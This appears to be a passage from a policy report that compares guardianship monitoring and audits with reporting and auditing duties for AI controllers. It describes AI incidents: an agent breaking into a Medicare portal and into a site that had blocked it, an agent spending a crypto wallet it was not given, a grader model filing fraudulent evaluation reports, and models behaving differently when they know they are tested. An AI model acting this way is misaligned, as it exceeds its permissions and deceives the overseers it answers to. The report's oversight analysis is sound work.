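If Karen leaves one of Ruth's savings accounts off the opening inventory, she can empty that account and no later report will show a loss. The best time to check the inventory against bank and property records is therefore soon after Karen files it, while Ruth may still be able to say what she owned.

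Karen should then file two plans, a care plan and a financial plan. *Effective Monitoring of Guardianship and Conservatorship Cases* (Robinson, Hurme and Cobb, 2022) advises courts to use these as a benchmark for later reports. The care plan covers where Ruth lives, her treatment, her care and her activities. The financial plan gives a budget and explains how her money will last as long as the guardianship does. In Grace Brown's case in Ventura County, Angelique Friend was paying her husband's care company at a rate that would have used up all of Brown's money in less than four years. A financial plan that included the cost of care would have shown the judge this before the first invoice.

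Itemised spending lets the court test the figures. Suppose Ruth starts the year with $240,000 and receives $30,000 from her pension, and Karen spends $66,000 on her care. The year should end with:

$240,000 + $30,000 − $66,000 = $204,000

Now suppose Karen also writes herself a cheque for $10,000, which leaves $194,000 in the bank. She could omit the cheque and report a balance of $204,000, or she could add $10,000 to the care bills so that her total matches the bank's. A clerk who checked only the sums would miss both lies, but the bank statement would expose them because it lists the cheque. New Mexico also requires conservators to give three years of summary figures, so that a judge can quickly see whether the money is running down.

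The report should list every payment to the guardian's relatives or their businesses. Disclosure alone did not protect Friend's clients, so the report should also include an independent provider's estimate of the hours needed and the price.

The last part covers Ruth herself. *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) suggests that courts record the date and place of each visit by the guardian and whether it was in person, since infrequent visits can be a reason to investigate. Karen should also list major medical decisions, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, and write down what Ruth has asked for. If Karen keeps refusing Ruth's requests to go home, the judge should be able to read Karen's reasons.

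### Nineteen cheques and a blank column

In May 2026, California prosecutors charged Gregory Oveross, a professional fiduciary in the Los Angeles area, and his accountant, Faranita Corvalan, with grand theft. They accuse Oveross of stealing more than $6 million from clients over more than six years by altering bank statements and falsifying court reports. Both have pleaded not guilty and are awaiting trial, according to a CalMatters investigation that LAist republished that August.

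One client, Jean Elbert, had dementia, and her closest relative was a brother with Alzheimer's disease. The court appointed Oveross as her conservator in August 2018. Prosecutors say that over about a year he wrote himself 19 cheques totalling $670,000 from her accounts and left all of them out of his accounting.

A 2006 California law requiring more detailed accountings should have made such cheques hard to hide. The state's form has a column for the number of each cheque. Cheques normally come in numerical order, so a reader who sees 101, 102 and 104 should ask what happened to 103. Oveross left the column blank, and Judge Deborah Christian approved the accounting.

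Sandra Bean, the supervising probate judge in Alameda County, told CalMatters that missing cheque numbers would be "a big red flag". A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said an attorney reviews each accounting and confirms it contains all the required information, but would not discuss a pending case. If the allegations are true, Elbert lost the money despite a well-designed form and a reviewer, because nobody acted on the empty cheque-number column.

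Guardians may also take reports more seriously when a court has staff to follow up on the reports. Robinson and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2021, Texas state reviewers found reporting violations in 13 percent of cases in courts that had to employ monitoring staff. The figure was 39 percent in courts that usually relied on the county clerk's staff. The two groups of courts probably differ in other ways, such as size, so staffing may not explain the whole gap.

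Careful reading of Oveross's own documents would not have been enough. Prosecutors say he altered bank statements, so a court that asked him for statements might have received forgeries. It would be safer for the bank to send its records straight to the court. This would also help when a guardian moves money to accounts the court doesn't know about. Oveross told the court that the estate of another client, Guadalupe Rodriguez Diaz, had $1.6 million left for her heirs. According to prosecutors, he opened a second set of accounts and spent nearly all of it on himself and his associates. Records from the original accounts should have shown the money leaving.

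A blank answer should also stop a report from being accepted. In 2022 and 2023, Oveross filed annual statements with the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau without answering a question about whether he had settled any complaints. The Bureau relied on such answers because the 2021 notification law was still unfunded, yet it kept his licence valid both years.

An online form could have refused both the statement and the accounting until he filled the gaps. He might have typed something false, but a false answer is more useful to a monitor than a blank. An invented cheque number won't match the bank's records, and fiduciaries sign their annual statements under penalty of perjury. (An honest guardian who has lost a chequebook needs a box to explain the gap, and a member of staff should read the explanation before anyone approves the report.)

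When the Bureau suspended Oveross's licence, less than two weeks after his arrest, it asked him for a complete list of the people and estates he was managing. He was supposed to have reported this every year.

### Pennsylvania's alerts and Florida's missing number

Pennsylvania has required its courts to use a single online Guardianship Tracking System since December 2018. Guardians file their inventories and annual reports through it. According to the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts' *Guardianship Tracking System* (2022), a brochure for guardians, the system adds up the totals and makes sure guardians record all the required information.

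The system then automates some of the monitor's work. It reminds guardians of deadlines, shows court staff which reports are late and sends alerts about possible problems, such as lawyers' fees that no judge has approved or a change in where the protected person lives. If one court finds that a guardian has done wrong, the system can automatically notify every other court that uses the same guardian, which addresses the problem of judges seeing only one file at a time.

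OPPAGA's *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), a study by the Florida legislature's research office, puts the cost of Pennsylvania's system at $4.9 million to set up and $1.6 million a year to run. The set-up cost is less than prosecutors say Oveross stole. The benefit is harder to measure, and Teaster and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which monitoring practices best detect abuse. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it responds properly. Software that flags unapproved fees would not have helped Friend's clients once Judge Lund had approved the fees.

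Nevada has gone further in collecting evidence. After the April Parks case, it set up a commission on guardianship and later an office to check compliance. In 2023 it began building a portal that connects directly to protected people's bank accounts and credit cards through Plaid, a financial data service. Guardians enter information as they go instead of reconstructing a year from memory, and staff receive quarterly comparisons of recent and earlier spending. Nevada had spent $219,730 on the portal by August 2025 and planned to pilot it that October. A direct feed would have made altered bank statements useless, though it can't show whether a care company provided any care in return for a real payment.

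Florida's guardianship database shows how a small omission can undermine oversight. In 2022 the legislature ordered a statewide database that would let judges look up each professional guardian's cases, disciplinary record and overdue reports. The database was working by 2025, but it did not reliably show who was guardian to whom. In many cases, the court had entered the bondholder's name where the guardian's should have been. Several guardians may work for one company under the same bond, so the bondholder's name doesn't identify the individual.

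OPPAGA tried to match the records by name but could identify the guardian in only 3,649 of 6,478 active cases with a professional guardian, or 56 percent. One clerk knew of a guardian who had failed to file required reports, but the database showed the guardian as compliant because of a shared bond. In that clerk's circuit, a judge kept a separate spreadsheet of guardians' caseloads.

Florida already gives each professional guardian a registration number, but clerks in its 67 counties don't enter it in their case files. Adding the number would mean changing 67 local systems. That will cost money, but the expense is worth it to avoid a database that misidentifies the people it is supposed to track. Pennsylvania has also had trouble with duplicate identities, which its staff merge every week. Its guardians must use the system, so they notice and report when one of their cases is missing.

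In Florida's data, 35 percent of the active cases also had no information about whether the guardian had filed the required reports. Of the four judges OPPAGA interviewed, one used the database, two were waiting for access and one had never heard of it.

AI regulators could easily repeat the bondholder mistake. Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a landlord use the same model through three different suppliers. If their reports name only the supplier, their complaints will look unrelated to a regulator. Each report needs a permanent identifier for the controller and another for the exact version of the system, since a fault may appear in one version and not the next.

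### A report for the controller of an AI

Most parts of a guardian's report have a counterpart in what a controller should report. The table's last column matters as much as the others, because a controller's unsupported claims are no more reliable than a guardian's.

| What to report | For Karen | For the controller of an AI | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers held | The court's order and the inventory | Which decisions the AI makes or influences, about whom, and which accounts and records it can open | The organisations whose systems it uses |
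| Instructions | The care and spending plans | The controller's instructions to the system, its training goals, and every later change | A monitor that holds dated copies |
| Decisions made | Itemised spending | Decisions by type and outcome, with a random sample of complete cases | Banks, hospitals and appeal bodies |
| Conflicts of interest | Payments to relatives and their businesses | Income that depends on what the AI decides or recommends | Whoever pays the controller |
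| Harm found | Ruth's condition and wishes | Complaints, reversed decisions and unauthorised acts, with the dates they happened and the dates the controller found them | The people and organisations affected |

A company in Medicare's WISeR trial might use AI to help judge whether Ruth's knee operation meets the rules. Under "powers", the company would report that its system assesses requests but only a clinician may refuse one. Under "decisions", it would give the number of refusals for each treatment and how often appeals reversed them. It would also report how long its clinicians spent on each refusal, because a clinician who approves the AI's recommendation in ten seconds is a weak safeguard. Medicare could compare these figures with its own records of claims and appeals, as a court could compare Karen's accounting with the bank's records.

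The part of the report that covers the company's conflict of interest should be public, because Ruth and her doctor may not know about the conflict. Medicare already does, since it wrote the payment formula that created it, so reporting the conflict only to Medicare would do little for Ruth.

Instructions are the most sensitive item, and a company may reasonably object to publishing them because rivals could copy them and fraudsters could learn how to get round them. But it can give the full text to a monitor and publish a summary. The monitor should receive each version when the company starts using it, not when an investigation begins. Otherwise the monitor could not tell whether the text was new, just as a court that received Karen's care plan only after a complaint could not tell whether she had written it the night before.

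### What AI laws require

Legislators have concentrated on disasters. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

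The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining providers that break these rules in August 2026. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act suggests deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

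Compared with the table, these rules deal mainly with harm, and only when it is severe. None of the three laws generally requires a controller to list the income it earns from its AI's recommendations. If Meta charged sellers a fee and Muse began favouring those that paid more, that would not count as a critical safety incident.

The two American laws also leave out most organisations that use someone else's AI to make decisions. The EU's law does more to cover them. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, require automatic logs, a register of systems and notice to the people affected. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

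### The Medicare portal

Australia's experience with OpenAI shows how much a notice deadline can achieve. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending during internal testing in June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

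| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

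Services Australia couldn't repair the portal's flaw until it knew about it, and somebody else could have used the flaw in the meantime. Wanting to get the facts right first is reasonable, since a hasty notice might have alarmed people about medical records that the agent never saw. But a first notice needs to include only what happened, when, and which system was involved, and the full account can follow.

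SB 53 was in force in June, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report this breach to California. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the breach caused none of these. A threshold that high would also have excluded most of the frauds in this report. A useful rule would require controllers to notify any organisation whose system their AI had entered without permission, even if the damage was small.

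If such a rule had existed and the clock had started on 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline by two weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, which were almost two-thirds of the delay.

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after its agents' July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It had the records from the first day but had not examined them closely enough. If the deadline for reporting a breach starts at discovery, a controller has no reason to look for one. The rules also need to set how soon a controller must review the logs of any agent with internet access.

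The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A reporting law should name one office to receive notices and require it to acknowledge each one and pass it on.

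### What OpenAI chose to report

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in ways it did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

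*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 by mid-October. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the agent described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

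These reports are more candid than many guardians' accountings. OpenAI published embarrassing details, including agent outputs that raised doubts about whether the agents were acting ethically. It also said it had extended its monitoring to all its training and testing of this kind, which should help it discover incidents sooner.

But all 19 cases are examples of misalignment, in which the AI did something its developer had not authorised. It is as if Karen had reported each time a hired carer stole from Ruth, but did not have to report what she took herself. If a developer told its agent to favour a business partner and the agent obeyed, the developer would have no misalignment to disclose. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, but the framework does not cover this danger, so the rows on instructions and conflicts of interest would have to.

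The most recent of the 19 is also a reason not to rely on AI alone to read all these reports. On 6 October, Forlini writes, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. A regulator could still use AI to find blank fields or mismatched totals, but its staff should check the reports the AI flags and a random sample of those it passes.

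### The burden on good guardians and small firms

More paperwork could drive away the guardians courts most need. Karen has a job and no training in accounting, and Washington's form is already long. If she gives up, Ruth may get a professional guardian who charges Ruth for filling out the same form. Robinson and colleagues note that many problems with family guardians may come from unfamiliarity with their duties and with legal procedure. A harder form would cause more of them to break rules by mistake and wouldn't make them more honest.

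But much of the burden comes from how courts collect information, and courts can reduce it while asking for better evidence. Pennsylvania's system carries some details over from last year's report, so the guardian only has to update what has changed. With a direct feed from the bank, Karen would not need to copy out cheque numbers. Robinson and colleagues recommend simple forms in the languages people commonly use, and New Mexico provides its forms in English and Spanish. Courts could also stop charging guardians to file. Pennsylvania counties may charge a fee, according to Pennsylvania Courts.

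Courts can also ask for more where the risk is greater. Idaho uses a screening tool to identify the guardianships that need closer monitoring. A daughter who manages a pension and one bank account could file a short report, while a professional guardian who hires a relative's company would have to justify every payment. Family guardians can be dishonest too, so even the short report should include the bank's records.

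The argument that reporting is too burdensome is weak when the largest AI developers make it. OpenAI could search billions of runs once it decided to. The argument is stronger for a small company, which may have no lawyer and could spend months on a form designed for a company like OpenAI. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. But revenue is a poor measure of power over other people. A firm with ten employees might screen tenants for thousands of landlords, and wrongly rejecting a family does the same harm whatever the firm's size.

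A fairer test would be how many people the AI affects and how badly a mistake could hurt them. A small firm whose AI suggests recipes would report nothing. The firm that screens tenants would file the five items in the table, mostly from data its software already stores. It wouldn't have to write the long safety framework that California requires of the largest developers.

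## How often should audits happen, and who should do them?

In an audit, someone compares the claims in a guardian's report with evidence the guardian did not write, such as bank statements and invoices. A review is lighter, because the reviewer reads the report for gaps and odd figures but usually collects no outside evidence. Hurme and Robinson cite national standards in *What's Working in Guardianship Monitoring* under which courts should promptly review every report and independently investigate a person's money and well-being when necessary. Few courts have the staff to investigate everyone, so they have to choose whose accounts to audit, how often and how thoroughly.

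### Minnesota audits every new conservator

Minnesota created its Conservator Account Auditing Program in 2012. Conservators used to send paper records to local courts, often with boxes of receipts. They now enter transactions in an online system, and a central team of trained auditors checks accounts from across the state, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's conservator auditing program highlighted during United States Senate hearing* (2016).

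In Minnesota, one team audits every conservator's first annual account. It then audits accounts above $10,000 every four years, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *New program will increase audit frequency for conservator-managed accounts* (2018). A second team does lighter reviews of these larger accounts in the years between audits, and of smaller accounts after their first year, and can refer anything suspicious for a full audit. When an auditor takes on a case, the conservator receives a letter asking for supporting documents, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch.

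It makes sense to start audits with the first year. If Ruth lived in Minnesota, an auditor would find Karen's beginner's mistakes before Karen had repeated them for years. A dishonest conservator would know from the start that an auditor was coming.

By November 2016, auditors had raised concerns in nearly 12 percent of the cases they audited. They found possible losses, improper loans or spending, and conservators who mixed a client's money with their own. Audit letters often led conservators to repay money, and judges removed some conservators or ordered them to repay. But when the National Center for State Courts studied the state's most suspicious cases, it found that a concern does not prove theft.

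Auditors grade each account from 1 to 4, and a 4 requires a judge to look at the case. The Star Tribune examined more than 100 cases with that grade, and it warns that a clean audit does not always mean a conservatorship is going smoothly.

Trained auditors in Minnesota check protected people's bank accounts on a schedule, but the state has nothing as systematic for guardians who decide about housing and health. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025), which did not evaluate conservatorships, found that the courts relied heavily on others, including the people under guardianship, to bring them problems. Some people under guardianship may therefore have nobody checking on them. The courts also lacked reliable statewide data on who had a guardian. The judicial branch agreed with many of the findings, but replied that some of this work was not the courts'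 responsibility under current law and that some recommendations would need more money.

### Palm Beach has three levels of audit

Florida law requires court clerks to audit guardians' inventories and accountings. In 2011, Palm Beach County added a second check by the clerk's inspector general. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Annual Report Fiscal Year Ended September 30, 2025* (2026) lists four staff in the inspector general's whole office, who also audit the clerk's fees and investigate complaints about court records. The county has about 3,000 open guardianships, with assets estimated at more than $1 billion.

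The office works at three levels:

- At Level 1, staff look over the clerk's own audit worksheet to see whether the guardian's report is timely, complete and accurate.
- At Level 2, they examine the report itself and try to verify selected questionable items.
- At Level 3, they try to verify every significant item.

Anyone who suspects fraud can also contact a hotline, anonymously if they prefer. In 2025, 42 of the 80 contacts needed further monitoring, review or investigation.

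| Year to 30 September | Hotline contacts | Level 1 audits | Questionable spending and misreported assets found by the guardianship programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 161 | 60 | $1,247,027 |
| 2024 | 86 | 392 | $0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 34 | $515,305 |

The 392 audits in 2024 were part of a one-off effort to check an extended period of past reports. They identified no losses, but a complete report full of false figures could easily pass a Level 1 audit. The office's other work that year identified $510,574. That work included investigating complaints about professional guardians, where investigators at least had an allegation to start from. The office did those investigations for a state agency under an agreement that ended in July 2024.

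None of these amounts is a total for proven theft, since they include spending that the auditors simply couldn't verify. They also come from a small number of close examinations. The office issued three Level 2 reports in 2025, and at that rate it would need 1,000 years to report once on each open guardianship. (It also sent 29 memoranda to the court and the clerk's guardianship staff, so three reports understate its work.)

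The Palm Beach County Clerk calls deterrence the programme's biggest attribute. That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it, because a low total could mean either that guardians behaved well or that auditors looked closely at few of them.

### Texas checks the courts as well

Texas sends specialists from a state office to examine guardianship files in county courts. Since 2019 they have completed a first review in 249 of the state's 254 counties. Their work produced the earlier finding that 5,261 people had died without the court's knowledge.

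The Texas Judicial Branch's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* says that a 19-member team reviewed 7,590 files that year. Only 4,669 of the cases were still active, and 1,569 of those, about 34 percent, were missing required reports or inventories. The team also found 474 cases that were still open even though the person under guardianship had died.

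Most of that year's work was in 22 counties that had done badly in their first review. Compliance scores there had risen by an average of 11 percent. In Bell County, the number of cases with missing filings fell from 272 to 35. Some of the worst counties might have improved without a second visit, and the state had no comparison group. After the improvement, 35 percent of active cases in the 22 counties were still missing something.

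In Texas, if a judge's failure to act on a specialist's report looks like misconduct, the state office can notify the commission that disciplines judges. That power would have been useful in Ventura County, where nobody above Judge Lund stepped in.

The team's specialists mainly check whether guardians have filed what the law requires, so they are better at finding missing paperwork than missing money. In the 913 cases the team reviewed for the first time in 2025, it flagged nine concerns about people's well-being and no fraud, though there may have been no fraud to find. The state plans more financial audits in 2026, concentrating on high-risk estates.

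### What a year's delay costs

A simple model shows how much the timing and quality of audits matter. Suppose Karen starts taking s dollars a month from Ruth at a random point between two audits. Auditors come every T months, and each audit exposes her with probability q.

On average, the next audit is T/2 months away. It takes 1/q audits on average to catch her, which means two audits if the chance is one half and ten if it is one tenth. After the first audit there are therefore 1/q − 1 more to wait for, T months apart. The average duration of the theft is:

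T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2) months

Multiplying by the monthly theft gives the expected loss:

sT(1/q − 1/2)

If Karen takes $5,000 a month and each yearly audit has an even chance of exposing her, Ruth loses an average of $5,000 × 12 × (2 − 0.5), or $90,000. The table shows Ruth's average loss for audits of different frequency and quality.

| How often auditors come | Chance that each audit exposes the theft | Expected loss |
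|---|---|---|
| Every year | 50% | $90,000 |
| Every year | 90% | About $36,700 |
| Every three months | 50% | $22,500 |
| Every four years | 90% | About $146,700 |

Even a perfect yearly audit would let Karen steal for an average of six months before the auditor arrived, and she would take an average of $30,000 in that time. A mediocre audit every three months would keep losses lower. A yearly review that caught only about a third of thefts would limit losses as well as an excellent audit every four years. This is a good argument for Minnesota's lighter reviews between audits, if they catch that many.

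But the formula assumes each audit has an independent chance of catching the thief. An auditor fooled by one forged bank statement, like those Gregory Oveross allegedly produced, would probably be fooled by the next, so monthly audits would not help.

Courts generally don't know q, the chance that an audit catches a theft. GAO tested four states' certification programmes with two invented applicants, and a court could estimate q in a similar way. It could add fictional accounts containing a known theft to its auditors' queue and count how many they caught.

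### When theft stops paying

Audits may also prevent theft if guardians expect to lose by it. Suppose a guardian can steal an amount G, and the chance of capture is p. A guardian who escapes keeps G. One who doesn't must give it back and pay a penalty F on top. On average, theft stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

pF > (1 − p)G

Rearranged, the penalty must satisfy:

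F > G × (1 − p)/p

If Karen has an even chance of getting away with $90,000, a penalty above $90,000 makes the theft a bad bet. If her chance of being caught is only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $810,000, which she could never pay. If it is nine in ten, anything over $10,000 is enough. The penalty here includes fines and whatever a thief would pay to avoid prison or the loss of a licence.

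Repeated audits raise p. If three audits each have an independent 50 percent chance of exposing Karen, her chance of being caught is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and the necessary penalty falls to about $12,900.

The formula also assumes that thieves repay what they took, but those in GAO's cases often repaid little. If a convicted guardian repays nothing, the penalty must exceed G/p, which is twice the gain when the chance of capture is 50%.

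Both models are simplified. A thief may take everything at once, or stop when the money runs out. Ruth can't lose more than her $240,000, which would last four years at $5,000 a month. The first model also assumes that discovery ends the theft, though a judge can read an auditor's warning and do nothing. The second assumes that the guardian weighs the gains against the risk of being caught, but someone with urgent debts may not. Neither model includes the cost of the audits or the harm to an honest guardian whom an auditor wrongly accuses. They also don't apply to a needless do-not-resuscitate order, because the guardian gains no money from it.

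### Fixed dates, random dates and complaints

Fixed dates ensure that every account is audited, including those of people with no family to complain, but they also let the guardian know when audits will happen. If Karen starts stealing the day after an audit instead of at a random time, the average theft lasts T/q months. With yearly audits that each have a 50% chance of exposing the theft, Ruth's expected loss rises from $90,000 to $120,000.

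Completely random dates do not improve on that figure. If audits averaged one a year but came at unpredictable times, some gaps would last much longer than a year, and the expected loss would be $120,000 whenever Karen started. Random dates are more useful against a guardian who prepares for visits, for example by putting borrowed money back the week before. It is probably best to hold one audit in each period, on a date the guardian can't predict. Surprise is more useful for visits, because a guardian with notice can clean the house and fill the fridge. Bank records cover the whole year whenever the auditor asks for them, so surprise adds little to a check of those.

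Complaints direct auditors to likely trouble, as they apparently did in Palm Beach, and create little work when nothing is wrong. But they are a poor substitute for scheduled audits, because the most isolated people are the least likely to have anyone to complain for them. Audits that depend on a judge's request have a similar weakness. Oregon Judicial Department's *Conservatorship Audit Program* describes auditors who examine complex cases when judges ask for help. A judge who saw nothing wrong with Angelique Friend's payments to her husband's company would have had no reason to ask.

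Ideally, a monitor would use data to pick out the risky accounts. *The need for court reform* describes how the National Center for State Courts tried this with Minnesota's records. The center found ten apparent warning signs, including spending on clothes and restaurants, transactions in round numbers, and the number of bank accounts. On new cases, these signs could not distinguish the accounts that needed the most serious level of audit from the rest. The center decided not to recommend building them into court software, though it still thinks machine learning could do better.

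Until someone finds reliable warning signs, a monitor should audit everyone at the start, then combine regular checks with unannounced ones and follow up on credible complaints.

### Who should do the audits

A Maryland judge wrote in 1979 that "the court is the guardian" and that the person called the guardian is only its agent. If so, a judge who audits a guardian is partly checking the court's own work. The auditor should therefore answer to someone other than the judge who made the appointment. Minnesota uses a central audit team within the judiciary. New Mexico's courts went outside the judiciary and arranged for the Office of the State Auditor to audit conservators' reports.

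Palm Beach's inspector general reports to the county clerk, an elected official who does not depend on the judges. But the clerk's own staff do the first round of audits, which makes it awkward for the inspector general to expose their mistakes. As a check on the office itself, independent assessors examine its auditing every five years, and in 2023 they found that it met all current professional standards.

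Auditors also need the right skills. In Orange County, Florida, the clerks who audited guardians' accounts were not required to have financial expertise and had no formal training programme. The Orange County Comptroller's *Audit of the Orange County Clerk of Court's Administration of the Guardianship* (2021) examined 14 cases, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and found about $1.25 million in payments with no supporting evidence. Most of that money went on housing, so much of the spending may have been genuine. The clerks had not told the court that the evidence was missing, and some had known of conflicts of interest that nobody reported to the judge in writing. The clerk's office disputed parts of the report but said it had since changed many of its procedures.

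Charlotte County, also in Florida, has its internal auditors examine every financial filing. In 2025 they audited 194 original filings and failed 14, or 7 percent, according to the Charlotte County Clerk's *2025 Report on Guardianships* (2026). The audit fees averaged about $64 per filing and normally came out of the protected person's money. It seems unfair to charge people for checks on guardians they may never have wanted, but the fee is small, and a court can waive it. More important, guardians can't replace an auditor they dislike.

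AI developers could pay for audits in the same way. A regulator could charge them a fee, choose the auditors and decide how long the work should take, so that the developers would not be the auditors' customers.

### An AI can change before the auditor arrives

Karen will be the same person at next year's audit, but an AI agent might not be the same system next month, because its developer can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or let it make payments. If a company released a new model every three months and an auditor examined one a year, three of the four models would run without an audit, and people might have stopped using the fourth by the time the auditor published the results.

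Minnesota's rule for new conservators suggests treating a major change as a new appointment. A new model would trigger an audit, and so would a new training goal, access to more accounts, a new source of income from the AI's recommendations, or use on a new group of people. Where a mistake could be irreversible, as in medical care, the audit should come before the change takes effect. For a shopping agent, an audit soon afterwards might be enough.

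Companies would have a reason to describe large changes as small, or to split one large change into several small ones. So the monitor should also keep regular audits, and the auditor should see a list of all changes, including those the company considered minor.

Between full audits, a monitor could run a standard set of tests every week at little cost. By the formula, moving from yearly to weekly tests would cut the expected loss by about 98 percent if each weekly test were as likely to expose the fault as a yearly one. But identical tests would miss the same faults every week, so the monitor would need to vary them. It should also examine the AI's real decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that AI models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour, so an announced test could mislead the monitor just as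 an announced visit to a care home could mislead an inspector.

Under the deterrence formula, fines for AI companies might have to be very large. In the earlier example, Muse's users together overpaid by $20 million. If a company collected all of that money and had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $180 million on top of refunds. If audits were more likely to discover the overpayments, a smaller fine would be enough.

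### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor who saw only a company's published report could do little more than check that the company had answered every question, which is a Level 1 audit. Verifying the answers requires at least three kinds of records.

An auditor can learn what the controller asked the AI to do from its instructions, and what the AI could do from its permissions. In Medicare's WISeR trial, for example, an auditor would want to confirm that a company's software could not refuse coverage without a clinician. The decision records show what happened to people, and the auditor, not the company, should choose which ones to examine.

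These records are more useful together. If Muse recommended one shop unusually often, the decisions would reveal the pattern, and the instructions might show whether Meta had asked for it.

An auditor with full access could leak trade secrets, private conversations or details that would help someone attack the system. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the data there. Palm Beach handles a similar problem by giving its detailed audits to the court and withholding parts of them from the public.

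### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well its models stick to their intended behaviour.

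Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluation and use within the company. Transluce has a narrower task and six weeks to do it. Its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

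This is closer to a proper audit than testing a finished model from outside, since the assessors can see parts of the development process. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, a company could advertise an audit while preventing the auditor from disclosing what it wasn't allowed to examine.

But the access has limits, and many researchers find them too strict. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, matching an earlier pledge by Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). When OpenAI described the pilot in November, it said instead that the pilot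 met its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true, but says the pilot does not meet Altman's stronger pledge. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

An assessor's independence depends on more than who pays it. METR has said in the past that it did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. An unpaid assessor still needs the company to give it access, and may hesitate to publish something that would stop it from being invited back. Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI on methods to prevent OpenAI's models from scheming. This gives its staff useful knowledge, but they may now have to judge techniques they helped to test. OpenAI's protocols sensibly cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, but OpenAI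 still set up its own examination.

The bigger gap, also found in OpenAI's incident reports, is that the programme concentrates on whether OpenAI's models obey and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. The equivalent of auditing a guardian would be to check whether OpenAI had instructed or trained its models to serve the company's interests at users' expense.

### The three dismissals

Auditors also learn from people who work for the organisation they audit. A dispute over that kind of contact became public in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

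OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

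OpenAI gave a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

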